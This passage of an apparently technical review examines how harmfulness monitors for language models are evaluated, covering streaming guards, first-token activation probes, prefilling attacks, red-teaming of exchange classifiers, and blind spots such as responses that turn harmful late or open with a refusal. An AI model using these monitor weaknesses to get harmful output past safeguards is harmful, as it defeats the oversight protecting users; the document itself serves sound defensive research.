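| 0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

On average, the streaming monitor stopped a harmful response after processing 18% of it. It stopped about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of the tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

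When the 7B ordinary classifier ran token by token, it caught 98.4% of harmful responses but passed only 63.2% of harmless ones. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt would give almost the same results on FineHarm as a whole, catching 98.8% and passing 62.5%. The classifier may therefore have been judging the prompt when it had seen little of the response. The 7B streaming monitor passed 97.7% of harmless responses, so it must use more than the harmfulness of the prompt.

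A monitor that stops a response early may be detecting harm already in the text rather than predicting it. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words. A third of those words are marked as harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly through the text. The first tenth of a typical harmful response would therefore contain about 14 of them, which is more than the monitor needs. The monitor could also use differences in writing style, because before filtering, about 40% of the harmful responses came from a model without safety restrictions that Li and colleagues ran, while all the harmless ones came from WildGuard's data.

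### When the first alarm sounds

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compare probes and text monitors on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. Their four probes follow the designs of McKenzie and colleagues and use activations from layer 48. The two text monitors are the streaming version of Qwen3Guard and a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on the same data as the probes. They set each threshold using the highest score for each safe response in a separate set, which accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm within a single response.

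| Detector | AUROC, full response | Harmful responses caught during generation | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
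| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

A high score on full responses is weak evidence of good performance during generation. The fine-tuned monitor had almost as high an AUROC as Qwen3Guard, but it caught far fewer harmful responses and raised almost three times as many false alarms. The median position covers only the responses a detector caught, so this monitor's median of 15.8% excludes the 42.5% of harmful responses it missed.

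Qwen3Guard's median alarm came 3.4% of the way through the response, or at about the tenth token of a 300-token response. At that point it has little input beyond the prompt and the opening words. Its training encourages it to predict whether the rest of the response will be unsafe. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the Sing Team at Ant Group, the Qwen Team labelled tokens by generating several continuations from each point and counting how many were unsafe, then had a language model check the result.

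Guan and colleagues caution that the position of an alarm in a response doesn't show whether it came before the harmful content. An alarm 14% of the way through is early if the harm starts at the halfway point, but late if it starts in the first sentence.

### What a probe can detect at the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe on the hidden states at a response's first token to predict whether the full response will be harmful. The team, which is not the one that tested prompt probes on new datasets, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B answer prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three language models judged each full response, and the team kept only unanimous verdicts.

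In each layer, the method trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps only the numbers in the hidden state that the classifier still uses. It then groups the numbers that rise and fall together, averages each group and passes the averages to a small neural network. For Llama on the HarmEval benchmark, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648.

ForeSight's HarmEval results for Llama are much better evidence that the first token is informative than its results for Qwen3-8B. It was right on 79.1% of Llama's responses, while the published scores imply that always giving the more common label would be right on 60.5%. On Qwen3-8B's responses, its F1 of 83.1 was more than 26 points above the next best detector's, but the published accuracy and F1 values imply that only one of the 94 responses was harmful. ForeSight flagged that response and one harmless one,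 while the runner-up, Llama Guard 3, flagged it and nine harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues also took a classifier trained at the first response token and tested it at other positions. It was less accurate just before the response began, which they take as evidence that the first token adds information. But accuracy may also have dropped because activations at the two positions differ in general. A second classifier trained just before the response would give a fairer comparison. The first token should still add some information. When a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, choosing "I" or "Sure" as the first word can largely determine which it does, and the prompt activations can't contain that choice.

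Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposes a probe on the first few generated tokens to defend against prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes an agreeable start to the model's answer. A probe on the prompt tokens alone can't detect this text because it comes after them. Mitra's system stops generation when the response probe raises an alarm. The paper originally reported almost perfect detection, but Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code and states that the experimental results are not supported.

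Even without those errors, a high score would be hard to interpret because of how Mitra built the classes. One training set combined 600 harmful requests, all with an agreeable opening, with 45 harmless ones, only 15 of which had such an opening. A probe could separate most of these examples by the harmfulness of the request, the agreeable opening, or both. The judge that labelled the responses also read only five tokens of each, too few to contain much harmful material.

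A probe on the first response token could detect harmful content, the decision to comply, or information about the prompt carried forward in the activations. Harmful content is the least plausible, since a first word such as "Sure" contains none. Distinguishing the other two requires a test with both harmful and harmless requests, where some of each are answered and some are refused.

| Conversation | Score if the probe detects a harmful request | Score if it detects compliance | Score if it needs both |
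|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | high | high | high |
| Harmful request, declined | high | low | low |
| Harmless request, answered | low | high | low |
| Harmless request, declined | low | low | low |

ForeSight's prompts come from collections of harmful, toxic and jailbreak requests, so most of its test cases belong in the first two rows. A probe that only recognised harmful requests would do badly on these cases. ForeSight's success is therefore consistent with its probe detecting whether the model is about to comply, although the probe might also recognise which kinds of request the model tends to answer.

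An intervention also gives this interpretation some support. Wang and colleagues kept the first token fixed, shifted its hidden state in the direction that lowered the harm score, and let the model continue. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, so about half of the drop may come from disturbing the hidden state in any direction. The rest suggests that the state at the first token affects what the model writes next, as a decision to comply would.

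The harmfulness of the prompt also remains detectable during the response. SingProbe, the Sing Team's probe, gives each response token separate scores for the intent of the request, the safety of the response and the risk of made-up content. When the intent scores were averaged over the response, the larger of its two main versions reached an average F1 of 0.867 on six benchmarks of prompt harmfulness. The content of the responses may have helped, since a refusal suggests that the request was harmful. Even so, a probe meant to detect harmful responses could rely on signs of a harmful request instead of harm in the answer.

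### Responses that turn harmful late

Suppose a model answers the fake bank request by first explaining how banks contact their customers. The response could end with advice on spotting fraud or with the message asking for the neighbour's password. If both versions share their first 50 tokens, any detector that uses only those tokens gives them the same score and misclassifies one of them. An opening refusal sentence led several guard models to pass harmful answers, and it would mislead a detector that processes only that sentence even more.

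Ordinary test sets rarely reveal this weakness because most of their unsafe responses become harmful near the start, as the Sing Team points out. If 95 of 100 harmful responses comply at once and five turn harmful late, a first-token detector can miss all five and still have a recall of 0.95.

The Sing Team therefore built SingStreamBench, which has 210 manually checked examples and a larger version with 2,428. A language model read each response one sentence at a time, always together with the sentences before it, and marked where the text first became unsafe. Besides ordinary conversations, the benchmark includes

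- unsafe requests with safe refusals
- safe openings that continue safely
- harmful answers that start with background information or a disclaimer
- sets of questions in which the model answers harmless ones before a harmful one.

SingProbe's own training pairs unsafe requests with both harmful answers and refusals, so that the request alone doesn't determine the response label. The labels cover whole responses, which creates a problem for harmful answers with safe openings, because every token in the opening gets the label "harmful". The training reduces the influence of such tokens by weighting the error at token t in proportion to

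exp(β·p_t / T)

Here p_t is the probe's current estimate of harm at token t, and T controls how sharply the weights differ. When the probe's estimates are similar, β is near 0 and all tokens get nearly equal weight. As the estimates spread out, β rises to at most 1. With β at 1 and T at 0.5, three tokens with estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 get weights of 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The opening then adds little to the training on that answer, while similar openings in safe responses still train the probe to give them low scores.

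The table compares SingProbe with a version of Qwen3Guard and with three other training methods applied to the same model and data. CC++ and Kelp are the Sing Team's reproductions of methods from Anthropic and Alibaba. The score for a whole response is the highest score at any of its tokens. The token columns show how well each detector ranks tokens after the harmful turn above all others.

| Detector | AUROC, whole responses (210 examples) | AUROC, tokens (210 examples) | AUROC, tokens (2,428 examples) |
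|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 |
| CC++ | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| Kelp | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| Equal weight for every token | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B, strict) | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.853 |

Kelp was the best at identifying harmful responses but clearly worse than SingProbe and CC++ at locating the harm within them. A detector can therefore classify a response correctly without reacting to the harmful part.

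Even token-level AUROC can be high when a detector can't tell where a response turns harmful. For example, a detector might give a score of 1 to every token in a harmful response with 30 safe tokens followed by 70 harmful ones, and a score of 0 to every token in a safe response of 100 tokens. Each harmful token outranks the 100 tokens in the safe response and ties with the 30 safe tokens in the harmful one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (100 + 15)/130, or 0.88. Calculating AUROC separately within each late-turning response would reveal this, because the detector would score 0.5 there.

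Li and colleagues describe one case in which their monitor seems to have tracked a change in the text. The response begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damaging, then turns with "However" to people determined to do it anyway. The monitor reacted to that word, just before the harmful instructions, but one example can't show how often this works.

A more direct test would pair each response that turns harmful late with a safe continuation of the same opening. If the detector raised an alarm during the shared opening, it would do so in both versions, so the alarm would be at best a forecast and, in the safe version, a false alarm. An alarm raised only in the harmful version, after the two diverge, must depend on what the model wrote from that point on.

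## Harm that shows only when prompt and response are read together

Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. One user asks a model, "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" and another asks, "Is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia?" Suppose a test set contains both questions equally often, and the model answers each question "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time.

| Question | Answer "Yes" | Answer "No" |
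|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to mix them? | harmful | harmless |
| Is it dangerous to mix them? | harmless | harmful |

Each prompt leads to a harmful response half the time, so a text classifier that reads only the prompt is 50% accurate whatever it predicts. A classifier that reads only the response is also 50% accurate, but one that reads both can be right every time.

Reading both the prompt and the response doesn't help if the detector just adds a score for one to a score for the other. If "Yes" scores higher than "No", the detector ranks the two answers correctly for the "safe" question but wrongly for the "dangerous" question. If "No" scores higher, the reverse happens. Any difference between the two questions' scores cancels out in the same way, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever scores the detector assigns.

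A similar problem arises when an operator runs separate prompt and response classifiers and blocks a conversation if either one flags it. This kind of rule cannot block both harmful conversations without also blocking a harmless one. For example, flagging every "Yes" response and every "dangerous" question blocks both harmful conversations, but it also blocks the correct "Yes" to the "dangerous" question.

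Prompt swapping can show whether a detector does more than add. For prompts P1 and P2 and responses R1 and R2, the researcher calculates

I = s(P1, R1) − s(P1, R2) − s(P2, R1) + s(P2, R2)

Here s is the detector's score, and I is 0 for any detector that only adds a prompt score to a response score. For the earlier fake bank message, I is 3 − 0 − 1 + (−2) = 0. A detector that gives the harmful bleach conversations a score of 2 and the harmless ones −2 has an I of 8.

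Real conversations are rarely so balanced. Suppose 160 users ask whether the mixture is safe, 40 ask whether it is dangerous, and the model answers 5% of each group incorrectly. Eight of the ten harmful answers are "Yes", compared with 38 of the 190 harmless ones. A response-only classifier that scores "Yes" as more likely to be harmful has an AUROC of 0.80, only because more users asked whether the mixture was safe than whether it was dangerous.

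A longer answer, such as "No, the mixture releases toxic gas", contains most of the information a response-only classifier needs. A probe might work without the extra words, because the model's activations at "Yes" can depend on the question. If a response probe scored above 50% on the balanced set of one-word answers, those activations would have to contain information about the question. A linear probe could classify every case correctly only if the model had already combined the question and the answer in its activations.

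### Why two low scores don't rule out a shortcut

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built a similar pattern into SNLI, the dataset on which hypothesis-only classifiers had done well in 2018. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis so that the pair identified the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
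|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a classifier that reads only the prompt or only the response can do no better than chance on a dataset of only these nine pairs. One that reads both can label every pair correctly without understanding any of the sentences.

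The bleach questions and the code words get the same scores when a classifier sees only the prompt or only the response. However, the pattern that links prompt and response is the harm itself in the bleach questions, while in the code words it is a meaningless shortcut. Low scores on each half therefore don't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber tested whether real data contains shortcuts of this kind by training one classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone and another on each hypothesis plus the last noun of its premise. The first classifier was 70.10% accurate and the second 74.6%, while a classifier given the full premise reached 88.28%. Adding one noun therefore produced about a quarter of the improvement that came from adding the full premise. The second classifier also correctly labeled 15% of the examples that the first had got wrong.

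In one of these examples, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". Children in the training captions who look at a camera tend to be smiling, but the word itself doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber count the noun as a shortcut because it seems useless to a human reader. Arguably, a camera does make crying a little less likely, so some of the gain may come from weak but legitimate evidence.

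A method can also score well on a safety benchmark by comparing texts superficially. On *HarmMetric Eval*, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, ROUGE-1 recall scored 0.823 out of 1, the highest of any existing method, while the best language-model judge scored 0.750. ROUGE-1 recall measures how many words of a reference text also occur in the response. It had an advantage because the reference was a harmful answer to the same request, but it does not measure whether anything is dangerous.

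For a partial-input test, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber train a new model from scratch on examples with one side removed, instead of hiding that side from an existing model.

### Why one high score doesn't show that the rest is ignored

If a classifier can predict most labels from the hypothesis alone, a model trained on both sentences might never learn to use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether this happens. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model was 70% accurate, and the same kind of model given both sentences was 91% accurate.

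For the test, they picked examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had got right, since these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. They then edited the premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

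A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it would get an edited example wrong whenever it had got the original right. The table shows the accuracy of the full-input model, which Srikanth and Rudinger did not retrain on the edited examples. Each figure comes from 50 examples.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
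|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The model usually followed the edited premise, even though its training data contained strong shortcuts. The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, where it got 29 of 50 examples wrong. On another 300 examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was 75% for one direction of change and 76% for the other.

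Word-based classifiers with access to the full input were right on only 16% of the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% of the others. The edits are therefore unlikely to have added obvious verbal clues to the new labels. Srikanth and Rudinger had chosen many of the examples because these classifiers got them right before the edit, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the classifiers.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is an "agnostic" warning sign, because it shows that a full-input model might be ignoring the context but not that it is. The equivalent test for a guard model would keep a response fixed and edit the prompt until the correct label changed. For example, the fake bank message could first follow the request to obtain a neighbour's password, then a request from a bank's fraud team for an example to print in a leaflet. A guard that flagged both conversations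 would be ignoring the part of the prompt that determines the correct label.

### Detectors that get both sides but don't relate them

Replies that are harmful only in context were a problem for chatbots before the current guard models existed. For example, "I think so" is harmless alone, but not as a reply to a racist claim. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply for the DiaSafety dataset. Annotators first judged each reply without its message, and the dataset includes only replies that seemed safe alone.

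Even so, a classifier that read only the replies had an average F1 of 70.6, compared with 84.0 for one that also read the messages. Both classified each reply as "safe" or as one of five unsafe types.

| Class | F1, message and reply | F1, reply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Offends the user | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Gives unqualified medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 |
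| Agrees with a toxic statement | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |

The labelling method probably explains some of the high scores for replies alone. For medical advice and toxic agreement, Sun and colleagues used classifiers to find replies that offered advice or expressed agreement, then had people check a sample. The labels for these two unsafe types depend largely on features of the reply, and the reply-only classifier recognised these types best. Replies can therefore contain reliable clues to a label even when people judge them all harmless.

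Giving an existing detector more context can raise its score for the wrong reason. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, had an F1 of 11.5 for unsafe replies when given only the reply and 57.7 when also given the message, but its F1 for safe replies fell from 70.2 to 58.8. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic content in some of the messages. The detector was apparently scoring the message as well, without evaluating how the reply related to it.

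Training affects how much a detector gains from seeing the response along with the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports that, before fine-tuning, adding the response raised WildGuard's AUPRC from 0.041 to 0.615 and Llama Guard 3's from 0.037 to 0.252. The other three classifiers, including the two that detect prompt attacks, gained at most 0.055.

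Instructions matter in the same way when a general-purpose model is the judge. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several published sets of judging instructions. Under one set, with scores from 1 to 5, responses that only repeated the harmful request averaged 4.66, while harmful answers that began with a refusal averaged 4.01. The judge therefore rated repetition as more harmful than real help. Under another set, with scores from 0 to 1, the judge was told to treat irrelevant or unspecific responses as refusals, and repetitions averaged 0.015.

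Clear instructions don't always work. A third set states that a response that agrees to a request but contains nothing harmful is safe. GPT-4o still gave an average of 0.961 out of 1 to responses such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide included. It seems to have scored the agreement instead of the content, even though it was given both the prompt and the response.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

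In live red-teaming, Anthropic has compared separate classifiers for the prompt and the response with an exchange classifier, which reads both. In its older system, the response classifier did not see the prompt, so it could miss answers whose meaning depended on the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with one that reads the prompt first and then checks the response in that context as the model writes it.

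Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The study counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two later systems, which both evaluate whole exchanges.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
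|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries in the older system and 8.9 per million in the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also refused less production traffic, so its lower vulnerability rate didn't come from blocking more.

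The difference in rates could still be due to chance. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries, so if the two systems were equally vulnerable, we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. If the vulnerabilities were also independent, it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time.

The systems also differed in classifier size and in the model they protected. The older output classifier was a smaller model, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 for the response as well as the prompt, which is why it cost 50% more. The protected model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't expect this change to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They don't separate the effect of classifier size from that of reading the prompt. A cleaner test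 would run the same classifier on the same model's responses, with and without the prompt.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made their exchange classifier by applying their ordinary input classifier to whole exchanges, with no special training. The two later systems are harder to compare with the first two because the team changed the payments to red-teamers and half of the questions.

### How a probe learns from labels for whole exchanges

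The probe in the last system gets one label for each exchange but must score every token. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange is therefore labeled harmful, as in SingProbe's training.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray token has little effect. They then weight the training error at token t by

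w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all scored tokens k, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team set τ to 1.

Suppose an exchange has only three scored tokens, with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2. Their weights are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted error is 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all three tokens counted equally. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds very little to the error. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the last token is a false alarm, and the weighting raises the error from 0.74 to 2.10.

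In tests on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, probes trained with both steps did best and those trained with neither did worst. The best probe, which used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers of different sizes, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the activations provide information the text classifiers don't capture, although the study doesn't identify it.

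The probe's success on exchange labels may still come largely from the prompt. Reporting the highest score for the prompt and the response separately, and swapping the prompts, would help check this.

### When earlier turns change the reading

A message can look harmless on its own but be part of a harmful request when read with earlier turns of the conversation. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used attacks generated by three automated methods to measure how earlier turns affect the activations of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

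They calculated harmfulness directions from 100 harmful goals and 100 benign ones on matching topics. All activations came from the last token of the user's message. One direction used each goal as a single prompt, and another used the final turn of a whole conversation about it. The tests used 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset and gave the models different versions of the context:

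- the full conversation up to that point
- the current message alone
- a plain statement of the goal after harmless filler turns
- the full conversation merged into one user message.

AUROC was highest with the full conversation and generally lower when the researchers removed the earlier turns or merged all the turns into one message. It rose as conversations went on, most clearly for two of the three attack methods. Each direction generally worked best on attacks from the method used to produce it.

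Removing the earlier turns removes both the user's messages and the model's answers, so the result doesn't show which of them provided the information. Merging the turns into one message keeps the words, so the lower AUROC in that case suggests that the division into turns also matters. But a whole conversation inside one message is an unusual input, and that alone could change the activations.

The directions may also have separated the test cases partly by topic. They were calculated from matched pairs of goals, but the test goals were not matched. The benign test goals include questions about the Hollywood Walk of Fame and how to roast a turkey, which have little in common with the harmful ones. The attack methods are also designed to draw out harmful answers, so their conversations may differ in style from benign ones. Husieva and Alvarez describe their results as correlational and don't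 test whether changing the activations would change the outcome of an attack.

Activations in the response may behave differently. Husieva and Alvarez report that Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3's activations for its own final answer looked more benign as the turns of an attack accumulated. Merging the turns into one message made little difference in that study, which used only five manually written attacks and one model. If both findings hold more widely, a probe on the last user message could become more reliable during a long attack, while a probe on the response could become less reliable.

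### Reading a pair of scores

Even when a prompt-only and a response-only classifier predict the same label on the same conversations, most patterns in their scores have more than one explanation. Four tests can help decide between these explanations.

Matching the prompts, as Kadadekar did, keeps the request from revealing the label. Swapping the prompts is most informative when it changes the correct label, as with the bleach questions. A detector that gives "Yes" the same score after both questions is ignoring the prompt. Inserting a refusal sentence into a harmful answer, with a neutral sentence as a control, shows whether the detector relies on refusal wording.

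One check is to train a second detector of the same kind to predict whether the model refused or complied. If the two detectors rank conversations almost identically, the one trained on harm may be detecting refusal. Harmless answers that comply are the most useful cases, because a harm detector should score them low and a compliance detector should score them high.

That last test needs accurate refusal labels, which a list of stock phrases doesn't provide. In an example from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, a prompt asked for statistics to support an insulting stereotype, and Qwen3-8B replied that there was no credible scientific evidence for the stereotype. A detector that gave this reply a low harm score would be right, but the phrase list counted the reply as compliance.

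The AUROCs in the table are invented. The first four rows are for text classifiers, and the last compares a text classifier with a probe on the same side of the conversation.

| Scores | What one may infer | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 0.90, response 0.60 | In this dataset, the request predicts which conversations end in harm | The harmful prompts come from a source with its own style | Match the prompts and see whether the response score holds up |
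| Prompt 0.60, response 0.90 | The response contains clues to the label that the prompt lacks | The classifier recognises refusals, not harm | Insert refusals into harmful answers, then train on refusal as the target label |
| Prompt 0.90, response 0.90 | Either side is enough to predict most labels | The response repeats the topic of the request, so both classifiers use the same clue | Match the prompts, then swap them for a detector that reads both sides |
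| Prompt 0.55, response 0.55 | These classifiers found little in either side alone | The harm depends on the combination, or the classifiers are weak or the labels unreliable | Train on both sides together, then swap prompts so that the correct label changes |
| Text 0.90, activations 0.90 | The probe shows no advantage over the words on this test | The test is too easy to reveal one, or the two detectors succeed on different cases | Match the prompts for a response probe, or match the vocabulary for a prompt probe, then train both on refusal as the target label |
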